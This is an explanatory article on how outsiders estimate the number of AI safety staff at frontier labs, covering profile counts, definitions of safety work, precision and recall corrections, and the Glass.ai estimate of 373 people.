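# Counting safety researchers at AI labs from professional profiles, author lists and job postings

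## What is being counted, and why outsiders have to estimate it

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. There are only a handful, according to *Leading AI companies*, a page where the research organisation Epoch AI tracks the firms' models, computing power and workforce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are among the best known. These companies employ people to make their systems safe but do not regularly publish how many, so outsiders have to estimate the number from what the companies and their employees make public.

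Safety work at a lab includes both research and daily operations. The research involves trying to find out what a model is computing internally (mechanistic interpretability), testing whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and looking for ways to supervise systems whose work humans cannot easily check. The operational work involves building filters against harmful requests, securing the company's systems and watching for misuse.

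A *safety researcher*, in the narrow sense, is someone whose main job is technical research on making AI systems safe. *Safety staff* is a broader group that may also include people who work on security, misuse prevention, policy, user protection and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses).

### Who wants the number

Funders want this count because the value of paying for one more researcher depends on how many there are already. A foundation that believes a hundred people work on a problem will usually expect its money to make more difference than one that believes ten thousand do. For that purpose, the lab count is one part of a field-wide total that also includes non-profits, universities and governments.

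Journalists use the count differently, as one way to check the labs' frequent talk about safety against their spending. Parmy Olson makes this comparison in a March 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, describing investment in safety roles as a rounding error beside the money that goes into making systems more powerful (Olson, 2026).

Policymakers have also asked about computing resources. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* covers a 2024 letter in which US senators asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI had made that commitment a year earlier, when it announced a team to work on existential risks. By the time of the letter, it had disbanded the team and moved the staff elsewhere in the company. A pledge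 of computing power is very hard to check from outside, because only the company can see how it divides its machines among projects. Employees are easier to observe because they have professional profiles, they sign papers, and companies advertise their jobs.

### What the labs answered when people asked

Olson first asked the labs for staff figures, but they declined to provide them, according to the full text of her column, which Mint reprinted. She then turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched profiles and websites and identified 373 people at the four labs. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but again declined to supply their own figures. xAI did not reply.

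A questionnaire has worked little better. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, surveyed AI companies for its report card on them, the *AI Safety Index* (2025). It asked them to name each team focused mainly on technical safety research, describe the team's work and give its approximate number of technical staff. It published three companies' answers that July. xAI reported three people on a team that combined longer-term research with work on the model's defences, and one on product safety. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, said this information was confidential. OpenAI replied that it had multiple teams but gave no number.

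The Future of Life Institute asked the same question for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July of that year. This time OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects and named the two people who lead them, but again gave no headcount. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without giving their size. Z.ai, which had refused to answer a year earlier, answered "10+". xAI, which gave the only precise answer in 2025, was not among the five companies that returned the 2026 survey.

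Companies could leave the question blank with little consequence. In the instructions for the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Future of Life Institute told them they could skip anything difficult or inconvenient, and warned that it planned to publish all responses in full.

Olson reads the labs' silence as a sign that safety may not be the priority they claim. That is possible, but the silence is weak evidence for it, because by her own account AI firms are secretive about much else, including how they develop their models and what data they train them on. In Mint's reprint of her column, Anthropic also gives a reason with some substance, that its safety work is spread across all its key teams and "not siloed into one function". If that is accurate, Anthropic could not answer the question with the size of one department, but it could still choose a definition of safety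 staff, count the people who meet it and publish the result.

### What each public trace records

Outsiders estimate the missing figure from four kinds of public source. Employees write their own professional profiles, usually on LinkedIn, and decide when to update them. A company's team page is an official list that the company draws up for its own purposes and makes as complete as it likes. A paper's author list names people who contributed to work the lab decided to publish, whether or not safety is their main job. A job advertisement shows that a lab intends to hire.

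Job postings reflect hiring plans, which can differ widely from actual headcount. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that a team with 20 open roles might be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing for a research engineer could produce one hire, ten hires or none.

The traces also appear at different times. Suppose a lab advertises a job in January and the researcher it hires starts in May. She updates her profile in July, the lab adds her to its team page in September, and her first paper from the lab comes out the following spring. A count made in June from profiles, team pages and papers would miss her in all three, while a count of advertisements in February would include her job before she had it. The lab's own staff list, with some account of what each person does, would settle the count.

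### Headcount and full-time equivalents

Even an outsider who had that list would need to choose a unit. A *headcount* is the number of distinct people in a group on a stated date, whatever share of their time they give to the work. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) is a unit of working time, so two people working half time make one FTE.

In a group of ten, six people might work on safety all week while four spend a quarter of their time on it and the rest on products. The headcount is ten, and the full-time equivalent (FTE) figure is 6 + 4 × 0.25 = 7. Both numbers are correct. Counting only the people whose main job is safety lowers the headcount to six, which is below the FTE figure.

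That last case matters for a company that spreads safety work across many employees. If 200 engineers at a hypothetical lab each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would supply 20 FTEs of safety work. A count of people whose main job is safety would include none of them, while a count of everyone who does any safety work would include all 200. So Anthropic's complaint and a low outside estimate can both be right, because they may refer to different quantities.

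Public sources rarely show how people divide their hours, so methods that rely on them produce headcounts. To estimate full-time equivalents (FTEs), outsiders generally have to count people and then judge how much of their time goes to safety. Asking companies directly can also blur the two measures. The Future of Life Institute asked for FTEs but told companies to count each person only once, under their primary team. This prevents double counting, but someone who works three days a week on the safety team and two on another counts wholly towards safety, while a colleague with the opposite split doesn't count towards it at all. The answer would be a useful measure of the size of the safety teams, but not of how much safety work the company does.

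### Coverage, precision and recall

An outside count can be wrong because people are missing from the data or because the method misclassifies them. Three proportions describe these errors.

*Coverage* is the share of a company's staff who appear in a data source. If a lab employs 1,000 people and 800 of them have a findable profile, the coverage of profiles is 80%. Sorting those profiles more accurately cannot recover the other 200 people.

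*Precision* is the share of people flagged as AI safety staff who are AI safety staff. It falls when the method flags someone whose profile mentions "safety" because she works on fire safety. *Recall* is the share of all AI safety staff whom the method flags. It falls when the method misses an alignment researcher because her profile gives only a generic job title or because she has no profile.

False inclusions push a count up and omissions push it down, so a raw total on its own does not reveal which error is larger. With estimates of precision and recall, the correction is short:

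estimated true number = people flagged × precision ÷ recall

In an invented example, a search flags 400 people as safety staff. Checks on a sample show that 80% of them are safety staff, so about 400 × 0.8 = 320 of the flags are right. A separate test shows that the search finds 60% of people already known to be safety staff. If the 320 correct flags are 60% of everyone the search should have found, the full group is 320 ÷ 0.6, or about 533 people. The search wrongly included about 80 people and missed about 213, so its total of 400 was about a quarter too low.

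A list can include many people who don't belong and miss many who do, yet still give a good total, because the total depends on the ratio of precision to recall. If both were 70%, the formula would give 400 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7 = 400. The raw count would be exactly right, even though 120 of the 400 people listed did not belong there and another 120 were missing.

To measure precision, an analyst draws a random sample of the people flagged and checks each one by hand. Measuring recall is harder because it requires a list of real safety staff from another source, such as a team page, to check how many of them the search found. This test tends to overstate recall, since people whose safety role is known from one public source are probably easier to find in another than colleagues with little public presence. The corrected total is then too low.

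Recall also has to account for people who are missing from the data. In the example, recall could be 60% because 80% of safety staff have a profile and the search recognises 75% of those who do (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). An analyst who tested the search only on people with profiles would use 75% in the formula and get 427. To get 533, she must also divide by coverage, the share of safety staff who have a profile, which may differ from the share across the whole company.

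Small tests make the estimate imprecise. Suppose the 80% came from checking 100 flagged people and the 60% from looking up 50 known safety staff, both drawn at random. Sampling error alone would then give a 95% interval of roughly 400 to 670, so the estimate of about 530 is best reported with that range. Most of the width comes from the recall test, because it covers only 50 people.

Error rates measured at one lab may not carry over to another. Suppose a search flags 100 people at each of two hypothetical labs, and 80 of the 100 at each are safety researchers. If the search finds 80% of the safety researchers at the first lab, where job titles are descriptive, and 40% at the second, where they are generic, then the first lab has 100 safety researchers and the second has 200, even though the raw counts are equal.

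### What a published count has to state

The formula works only if the count comes with its error rates, and those rates depend on a definition of who counts as a safety researcher, because the definition determines whether a flag is correct. Z.ai's "10+" refers to a team whose stated scope is immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The team would count towards safety staff in the broad sense, but on that description it might add nothing to a count of people doing longer-term safety research. The same list of names can therefore have high precision under the broad definition and low precision under the narrower one.

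The date of a count matters because these companies change size quickly. Tetley (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of 2026. A hypothetical safety group of 100 that grew at the same pace would reach about 178 by December, so an accurate count from March would by then be far too low. The safety group's share of staff can also be miscalculated. Those 100 people are 2.2% of 4,500 but 1.25% of 8,000, so dividing an old safety count by a newer company total would make the share appear to fall even if it hadn't.

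Without a date, a reader cannot tell whether two counts disagree or simply describe different months. Without a definition, a reader cannot check whether people were flagged correctly. Without precision and recall, a reader cannot correct the count for errors, so 400 people flagged might mean 300 real safety staff or 700.

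## Who counts as a safety researcher when job titles do not say

A definition of safety researcher is useful only if public evidence shows who meets it. At several AI labs, a large share of employees have the title *member of technical staff*, which covers researchers and engineers, whatever they work on. The person who sorts profiles into categories (called a *coder* in survey research) has to use other evidence to work out what these employees do, and then needs a rule for those whose work is only partly about safety.

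### One title for researchers and engineers

Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses job postings and LinkedIn profiles, estimates that the share of staff with the title is 33% at Anthropic, 30% at OpenAI, about 50% at Reflection and 75% at Thinking Machines Lab (Dunham, 2026, *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*). An earlier analysis of LinkedIn by Nick Bloom and a colleague at Stanford University found 39% at Anthropic, 31% at OpenAI and 26% at xAI in December 2025, according to Sky News Arabia's *مسمى وظيفي "غامض" ينتشر في شركات الـ AI.. فماذا يعني؟*. The two analyses differ in date and sources, so the lower figure for Anthropic may not reflect a real fall.

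These are shares of the whole company, including sales and finance. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff in about a year, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which covers a report that Anthropic based on its own employment records. If only technical employees hold the generic title, about three in five of them use it (39 ÷ 61 = 64% on the older figures, 33 ÷ 56 = 59% on the newer ones). The estimate is crude because it divides a share of public profiles by a share of actual staff, but it suggests that the generic title is normal for technical work at Anthropic.

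OpenAI chose the title "member of technical staff" because its founders did not want to divide people into researchers and engineers. 一色's *なぜAI企業は社内で「ソフトウェアエンジニア」と呼ばなくなったのか 広がる「MTS」と職種の未来* takes this explanation from a 2023 post by co-founder Greg Brockman, who got the idea from the computer scientist Alan Kay. Kay had told him that the research centre Xerox PARC used the title. Anthropic gave a similar reason in *Join the team*, a 2025 version of its careers page, which said that large models had dissolved the boundary between research and engineering and that hires of both kinds "all share a single title". The later *Shape how AI meets the world* still says that Anthropic's engineers do lots of research and its researchers lots of engineering, but it omits the sentence about the title.

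Secrecy may also play a part. Caelan Wilkie-Rogers, the Revelio economist whom Dunham interviewed, suggested that a broad title hides what people do from rival recruiters, though he said he didn't know for certain why the labs favour it. Oracle makes the title more informative by putting a rank in front of it, and 一色 cites a Micron advertisement that adds the field of work. The AI labs usually leave out both on staff profiles, so a coder who sees only the title can't tell an alignment researcher from an engineer who makes training runs faster, or a team leader from someone who was an intern last year.

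Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. Their job titles identify 60 as safety staff and rule out 640. The other 300 have the title "member of technical staff", and the coder knows nothing else about them. The true total could be anywhere from 60 to 360. A coder who has to answer yes or no will probably put most of the 300 under "no", and the published count will be close to 60 with no sign of the uncertainty. A "cannot tell" category would show how many people could not be classified, so readers could see why they should not compare this lab with one where most people have descriptive titles.

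### What else a coder can use

The free text of a profile is the most useful evidence when an employee has written any. Job advertisements show what wording helps, and they often include the specific job titles that profiles lack. Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* names the team, describes its work as reverse-engineering trained models, and presents this as a way to make advanced systems safe. A coder who found the same description on a profile could classify its owner with little doubt.

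Searching for keywords is much less reliable, because Anthropic describes the whole company in the language of safety. Its job posting *Research Engineer, Pre-training* is for work on the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The posting opens with the company's mission of building "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems" and then mentions safe AI and alignment with human interests. A search for "safe", "aligned" or the stem "interpretab" would flag this posting and any employee who pasted the same company description into a profile.

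Deleting the standard company description before searching solves only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* advertises a job building large-scale machine-learning systems, with tasks such as making a computing cluster more reliable, but the role description itself calls for someone who cares about "making safe, steerable, trustworthy systems". Many people at a lab could sincerely say the same of themselves, so the coder needs to know what work the person does.

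A team name is better evidence than a keyword, but people on the same team can do very different work. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes a 2026 advertisement for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, who would help communicate the company's safety efforts. An analyst who classifies jobs by subject would count this person as safety staff, while one who classifies them by task would count the person as communications staff.

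Publications can show what someone has worked on when their profile gives only a generic title. Anthropic says all its papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, so author lists include many people who don't call themselves researchers. But a paper shows only what someone contributed to at one time, which may have been a small part of their job.

Previous employers are the weakest clue. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro as its head of preparedness in February 2026. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) notes that he had previously appeared as a member of an AI safety team at Anthropic. His earlier team was informative, but a coder who saw only "Anthropic" would have learned little.

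Peter Bailis was chief technology officer at Workday, a business-software company, before joining Anthropic. He is now a member of technical staff working on reinforcement learning engineering, according to The Next Web's *Workday’s CTO traded his C-suite title for a technical staff role*. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Labs use it both to improve models' coding and to make them refuse dangerous requests, so even a fairly specific job description can leave it unclear whether someone is a safety researcher.

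### Three definitions and eight hard cases

Even when we know exactly what someone does, whether they count as a safety researcher depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers technical research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability. A middle definition adds safeguards, misuse prevention and evaluations of dangerous abilities. A broad definition also includes security, policy and user protection, so it comes close to counting all safety staff.

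The table applies all three to the same eight people, assuming that the work described is each person's main activity for the lab. "Conditional" means that the work fits the definition but the person is not a regular employee, so the answer depends on whether the count includes temporary and outside workers.

| Person | Narrow | Middle | Broad | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
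| Interpretability researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Post-training engineer who trains refusals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes throughout if the job is mainly alignment research |
| Security engineer | No | No | Yes | Whether the engineer protects AI models or ordinary office systems |
| Policy analyst | No | No | Yes | Whether the policy work concerns AI risk or other company interests |
| Red-teamer on contract | No | Conditional | Conditional | Length of the contract and hours worked |
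| Fellow researching alignment on a temporary programme | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Whether the programme is running on the date of the count |
| Manager of a preparedness team | No | Yes | Yes | Whether managers count by their team's work or their own |
| Bug bounty participant who looks for jailbreaks | No | Conditional | Conditional | Whether one accepted report is enough |

Of the eight people, one regular employee counts as a safety researcher under the narrow definition, three under the middle one and five under the broad one. Including the conditional cases raises the totals to two, six and eight.

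Post-training engineers are hard to classify because post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes how a model behaves, serves several purposes. In the same week, an engineer might train a model to refuse help with a weapon, which is a safeguard, and to stop refusing harmless medical questions, which mainly makes the product more useful. Both tasks use much the same methods. Under the main-job rule, whether she counts as a safety researcher depends on how she splits her time, which her profile is unlikely to show.

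An engineer who stops outsiders from stealing a model also stops them from running it without its safeguards, so there is a reasonable case for counting security work as safety work. But any large software company needs security engineers, so including all of them could make a lab look unusually committed to AI safety when its security staffing is ordinary. Someone classifying profiles could limit the category to people who protect the models themselves, if the profiles are specific enough.

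Managers need a separate rule. According to the listing Tang describes, Scandinaro's job includes making sure that OpenAI develops and deploys AI systems safely and prepares for their risks. Excluding him because he leads the work instead of doing experiments would leave out one of the company's most senior safety people. Classifying managers by what their teams do avoids this, but it doesn't work for executives whose teams do all kinds of work.

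Glass.ai included fellows and bug bounty participants when it searched for safety staff, according to Mint, even though Olson's column describes the people it found as working full time. Anthropic funds and mentors its fellows in cohorts, one of which was due to start on 20 July 2026, so a June count could miss people an August count would include. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report flaws, and someone who sends in one report would add as much to a headcount as a researcher who works on safety all year.

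Hard cases exaggerate how much the definition matters, because clear cases, such as salespeople, are classified the same way under all three definitions. The effect on a lab's total depends on the size of each group. Suppose a lab has 60 alignment and interpretability researchers, 90 people on evaluations, safeguards and misuse prevention, and 190 on security, policy and user protection. Its count of safety researchers is 60, 150 or 340, depending on the definition. Adding 20 alignment fellows, 30 contract red-teamers and 300 bounty participants raises those counts to 80, 500 and 690. Bounty participants would then make up 60% of the middle count while probably contributing very little working time.

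### The objection that safety work is spread across teams

Even a carefully chosen definition can miss work that people do outside safety teams, which was Anthropic's objection to the Glass.ai count. Google DeepMind also said that people contributed to safety across the company. OpenAI's reply was different, as it said that it had large and growing teams working on safety. The argument from embedded work has three premises:

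1. People outside the dedicated safety teams do work that makes the company's AI systems safer.
2. This work takes up a lot of time, or is the main job of many people.
3. The outside count leaves most of it out.

If all three are true, a count of dedicated staff substantially understates a lab's safety effort.

Some safety work almost certainly happens outside safety teams. An engineer who trains models to refuse harmful requests, for example, could easily belong to a general post-training group. Counting only safety teams would miss such people and distort comparisons between labs, because a lab that put them all in a safety department would appear to do more safety work than one that had them do the same work in other teams.

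The amount of embedded work is much harder to establish. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market filing, says Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 56% of them were technical, that is nearly 3,000 people. If those people spent an average of 2% of their time on safety, they would supply about 60 full-time equivalents, and at 20% they would supply about 600. Both figures could fit the statement that safety is embedded across all key teams, and nothing Anthropic told Olson helps an outsider choose between them.

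It is also unclear how much of this work Glass.ai left out. The firm looked beyond dedicated teams and included some people with generic titles, so the objection only partly applies to its method. But it could recognise an embedded safety engineer only if a public source described her work, which is less likely when her title is generic.

Anthropic also made a claim that is easier to test. Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at the company, and according to Mint, Anthropic replied that the number of employees with a "day job" in reducing AI risks was materially higher. An ordinary headcount should include anyone with that day job, whatever their team, so this claim doesn't depend on adding up small contributions from thousands of colleagues. If Anthropic is right, Glass.ai missed many people it should have found. But Anthropic would need at least a rough total of its own to know that the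 shortfall was material, and it did not provide one.

When a lab says that safety work is embedded across its teams but gives neither a headcount nor the share of working time spent on it, there is no clear limit on who counts. In *Join the team*, Anthropic describes building reliable, trustworthy and secure systems as a "collective responsibility" and tells applicants that none of its staff are bystanders to the mission. Counting everyone who shares that responsibility would make all 5,300 employees safety staff, and the total would rise with every hire, including in sales.

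### What would make the claim testable

Anthropic has published the share of its computing power that goes to safety. In a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the computing power for AI research and development and 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research and development, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. To calculate those percentages, Anthropic had to decide which projects counted as safety. It could publish the rule it used and apply it to people's time as well.

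The share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety doesn't show what share of its staff work on safety. A small team training a large model can use far more computing power than a large team reading transcripts of a model's behaviour, so a lab could devote 6% of its computing power to safety and a much higher share of its staff.

The company could measure staff time directly with a short survey asking a random sample of technical employees how many hours they spent last week on each task in a published list. Suppose 200 people answered and the average share for safety tasks was 8%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points because most people reported none and a few reported nearly all their time. The 95% interval would run from about 5% to 11%. For 3,000 technical staff, that means roughly 150 to 330 full-time equivalents, which is precise enough to distinguish 60 from 600.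 Employees might round up if they know the company wants a high figure, so ideally an outside body would run the survey.

Team rosters would help with the headcount. For each team, a lab would state the main task and how many people have it as their primary team, listing contractors and fellows separately. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute the names of its safety subteams in 2026, so it would only have had to add the numbers. A lab that worries about recruiters could show the names to an auditor and publish the totals. Anthropic's report on its changing workforce shows that the company can already sort employees by department and level.

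Outsiders can test their judgments without the labs' help by having two coders classify the same profiles independently, using the same written definition, and reporting how often they agree. Suppose the coders read 200 profiles. One flags 40 people as safety staff and the other flags 50, with 30 on both lists. They also agree that 140 people are not safety staff, so they agree on 170 of the 200 profiles, or 85%.

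That sounds better than it is, because most employees are not safety staff and two coders who guessed would often agree on "no". Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

One coder flags 20% of the profiles and the other flags 25%. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of cases and both say no in 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, so they would agree 65% of the time. They actually agree 85% of the time, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Both coders flag only 30 of the 60 people that at least one of them flags.

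The 30 disputed profiles can help show why the coders disagree. If most belong to security engineers, the coders need a clearer rule about security. If most belong to people with a bare title, a better rule won't help, because the profiles lack the necessary information. High agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right. Two people who mark every unexplained member of technical staff as "not safety" will agree on all of them but be wrong about the alignment researchers. To find that error, they would have to check a sample of their answers against a team roster or ask the employees.

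## Counting from professional profiles

A *profile count* is a headcount made by collecting and classifying public professional profiles, mostly from LinkedIn. Profiles can in principle cover a lab's whole workforce, while author lists cover people who publish and job postings cover people a lab hopes to hire. Glass.ai found its 373 people at four labs this way.

### From a company name to a number

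The analyst starts by listing everyone whose profile names the lab as their current employer. LinkedIn treats a job with no end date as current, so the list can include people who have left. Researchers at Google DeepMind might give their employer as "Google DeepMind", "DeepMind" or just "Google". A search for the full name would miss some of them, while a search for "Google" would return a huge number of people who have nothing to do with DeepMind.

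The analyst then removes false matches. Investors, advisers and contractors paid by a staffing agency sometimes list a company among their current positions. Other people work for a different firm with the same name, a problem LinkedIn also faces in its own products. *LinkedIn Sales Insights*, a page in the staff handbook of the software company GitLab, describes a LinkedIn tool that matches companies by name, website and address and scores its confidence in each match from 0 to 5. An analyst working from a profile may have only the name.

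The analyst next classifies people by their job titles and whatever else they have written about their work. Safety language can mislead the analyst, as it does in job advertisements. According to Marketing Brew, Anthropic advertised in 2026 for a head of "GTM narrative" (go-to-market, or sales and marketing), whose duties included telling business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI".

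The analyst can catch some of these mistakes by checking company pages and news articles, which may also show what people with generic titles do. News articles mostly help with senior staff, since newspapers rarely report that an ordinary engineer has changed teams.

Finally, the analyst counts everyone left on the list and states the date, because a count can quickly become out of date, as it did at OpenAI. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI listed Preparedness among its safety subteams and named Johannes Heidecke as one of two safety leaders. Later that summer, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and given senior staff on other teams responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk. Heidecke had also left, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team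 as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A March count would include people whose team was gone by September, though many of them might still have been doing safety work elsewhere in the company.

Suppose a search for a lab's staff returns 1,240 profiles, and an analyst removes 240 that belong to investors, contractors and employees of other firms. She flags 70 of the remaining 1,000 as safety staff. After checking other sources, she drops eight who do something else and adds 13 with generic titles who are listed on safety teams on the lab's own pages. Her count is 75, or 7.5% of the workforce she found.

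Removing false matches can matter more for the percentage than for the headcount. If she had left them in, she would probably still have counted about 75 people, because few investors have safety titles, but she would have divided by 1,240 and reported a share of 6%.

### What Glass.ai found

Olson published the Glass.ai figures on 18 March 2026. According to Mint, Glass.ai searched news articles and other online sources as well as profiles and company websites. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together had an estimated workforce of more than 11,000, so the 373 people made up at most 3.4% of it.

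Anthropic accounted for 119 of the 373, which leaves 254 for the other three labs, and Olson did not give separate figures for them. xAI's share may well be small, because the company reported only four full-time equivalents on technical safety teams in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). If that was still roughly true in March 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about 250 of the people Glass.ai found between them. But Glass.ai looked for a wider range of jobs than the institute had asked about, so it could have found more than four people at xAI.

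The definition was broad, covering people who align AI tools with human values, people who keep those tools secure and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. The 373 are therefore safety staff rather than safety researchers. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which covers only technical research, has 45 full-time equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined.

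Olson also did not say how the 11,000 employees divide among the labs, but other figures allow a rough check. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees before its planned expansion in 2026, and Olson puts Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000. If the total was between 11,000 and 12,000, Anthropic and xAI together had 2,500 to 3,500. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, its 119 safety staff would make up 3.4% to 4.8% of its workforce. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together could have had at most 254 safety staff, or 3.0% of their 8,500 employees.

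So Anthropic appears to have had the larger share, but the gap is too small to rely on. The staff totals come from different sources, and Glass.ai may have found a higher proportion of the safety staff at one lab than at another.

### How Glass.ai works

Glass.ai describes its usual method in *How our AI research capability works*, an undated page about its services. The firm first agrees the search requirements with the client, reads an initial set of websites and social media, and gives the client a sample to review. It then refines the search, reads more deeply and matches its results to official sources. Finally, it runs automated quality checks to remove anomalies before delivering the data.

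Reviewing a sample early lets a client spot a misunderstanding before it affects thousands of profiles. If Olson reviewed one, she could have seen whether the search was picking up fire-safety officers or missing alignment researchers. But her column doesn't mention such a review, and the page describes Glass.ai's general service rather than its work for her.

The method also seems better suited to counting companies than to counting employees who do a particular kind of work. Glass.ai can check a company against an official business register, but no public register records who works on AI safety. The firm estimates that 80% of businesses worldwide have useful content on the web, but this doesn't show what share of an AI lab's staff have informative profiles. Glass.ai also claims "state-of-the-art precision" in recognising people, companies and products in text, but it doesn't give a rate.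 Even a very high rate wouldn't show how often it correctly decides that a person works on safety.

### Full-time staff and bug hunters

Olson describes the 373 people as working full time, which is hard to reconcile with the broad criteria Glass.ai used to give the companies the benefit of the doubt. Fellows may well work full time while their contracts last, but many bug bounty participants look for flaws alongside another job. OpenAI treats bounty participants as outsiders. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, it listed its bounty programme and a grant programme for cybersecurity research under third-party collaboration on security.

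The difference may have an innocent explanation, such as Glass.ai searching for bounty participants and finding hardly any, or Olson using "full time" loosely to mean people with a safety role. Without a breakdown of the 373, readers can't tell how much the difference matters.

Counting bounty participants would inflate the percentage as well as the headcount, because they are not among the labs' 11,000 employees. If 40 of the 373 were outsiders, the labs would have 333 safety employees, or 3.0% of their staff instead of 3.4%. The 40 is an invented figure, but Glass.ai could easily replace it with the real number.

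### How far off the total could be

The broad search criteria probably included some people who shouldn't have been counted, and Olson acknowledges that the analysis probably missed relevant staff at every firm. She gives no error rate for either.

The table shows how much the errors could matter. It corrects the count by multiplying the 373 people flagged by precision and dividing by recall, using invented rates for both. Recall here counts people with no profile as missed.

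| Share of flagged people who are safety staff (precision) | Glass.ai finds 40% of safety staff | Glass.ai finds 60% | Glass.ai finds 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 560 | 373 | 280 |
| 80% | 746 | 497 | 373 |
| 95% | 886 | 591 | 443 |

The results range from 280 to 886, or about 2.5% to 8% of 11,000 employees. The high figures are plausible because a search could easily find only 40% of safety staff if most of the others list only the title "member of technical staff" on their profiles.

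Olson's broad conclusion holds despite most of this uncertainty. For safety staff to make up a tenth of the workforce, there would have to be about 1,100 of them. Glass.ai found 373, so even if all of those were correct, its search would have to have missed about two-thirds of the labs' safety staff. That could happen under a generous definition of safety staff, but it would take a very large error.

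Her more specific claims are less secure. She suggests everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large plane could hold them if there were 373, but not if there were 886. She also compares investment in safety roles with the money that goes into making AI more powerful. A headcount can't settle that comparison, because pay varies widely and much of the cost of AI research is computing power.

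### What to make of the labs' objections

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic know who works for them, so their view that the estimates were too low deserves some weight. Anthropic's claim about people whose day job is reducing AI risks is fairly specific. Its employees would probably know if the claim were badly wrong, and some of them talk to journalists, so the error could become public.

But companies have a reason to call an unflattering number too low. A lab that thought the estimate was about right or too high would probably have little reason to say so. Olson could therefore have received similar replies whether the true total was 400 or 1,000.

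The labs may also have used a broader definition than Glass.ai did. A lab that counts content moderators, for example, could sincerely conclude that Glass.ai had missed hundreds of people.

So the replies are modest evidence that the real number of safety staff is above 373, but almost no evidence of how far above. If Anthropic's true figure were twice the estimate, the total for the four labs would be 492, or 4.5% of 11,000. If the true figures at all four were twice the estimates, it would be 746, or 6.8%. The labs had already declined to give their own figures before Glass.ai began its search, so their refusal doesn't show that the firm was right.

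### Who could repeat the count

LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members from scraping profiles, which means copying them with automated software. A researcher who scrapes thousands of profiles could lose her account and be sued for breach of contract.

The best-known court case on scraping profiles, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, gave scrapers only partial protection. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2022, a US appeals court held that scraping public pages probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. But later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. In January 2025, LinkedIn also sued Proxycurl, a company that sold profile data, accusing it of using fake accounts to collect the data. Proxycurl closed that July.

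Someone could still read profiles one at a time. At two minutes each, 11,000 profiles would take about 367 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. A lab with 1,000 employees would take less than a week. LinkedIn limits how many searches an account can make, which might slow the work, but a researcher could probably check a single lab by hand.

Most people who want to count safety researchers at several labs will have to buy data. Josh Bersin's *People Data For Sale* (2025) describes a large market of firms that assemble professional profiles from public records, scraped web pages and smaller suppliers. These firms include People Data Labs, Coresignal and Revelio Labs, which estimated how many AI lab employees are members of technical staff. Researchers who buy the data don't have to scrape LinkedIn, but they depend on the supplier's decisions about which profiles to include and how often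 to update them. If Glass.ai found 373 people in March and a researcher using another supplier found 450 in October, the increase might come from hiring or from the change of supplier.

LinkedIn's own products are a poor substitute. Its Sales Insights tool shows company reports on screen but doesn't let users export them, according to GitLab, so other researchers couldn't check the data behind a published figure. *A Practical Guide to LinkedIn Advertising Reach Data for Social Science* covers how social scientists use the audience estimates that LinkedIn offers to advertisers. The estimates don't reveal individual profiles, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking whether a person was classified correctly. They also work badly for small groups. LinkedIn requires an audience of at least 300 people for an advertising campaign, and Glass.ai found only 119 safety staff at Anthropic.

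The Private-Sector AI Indicators dataset, which ETO's *Documentation* describes, is a free public source of figures on AI-related research, patents and hiring at hundreds of companies. Its publishers last updated it in October 2025 and archived it in May 2026, so it could help with the history of a lab's AI workforce, but not with a current count.

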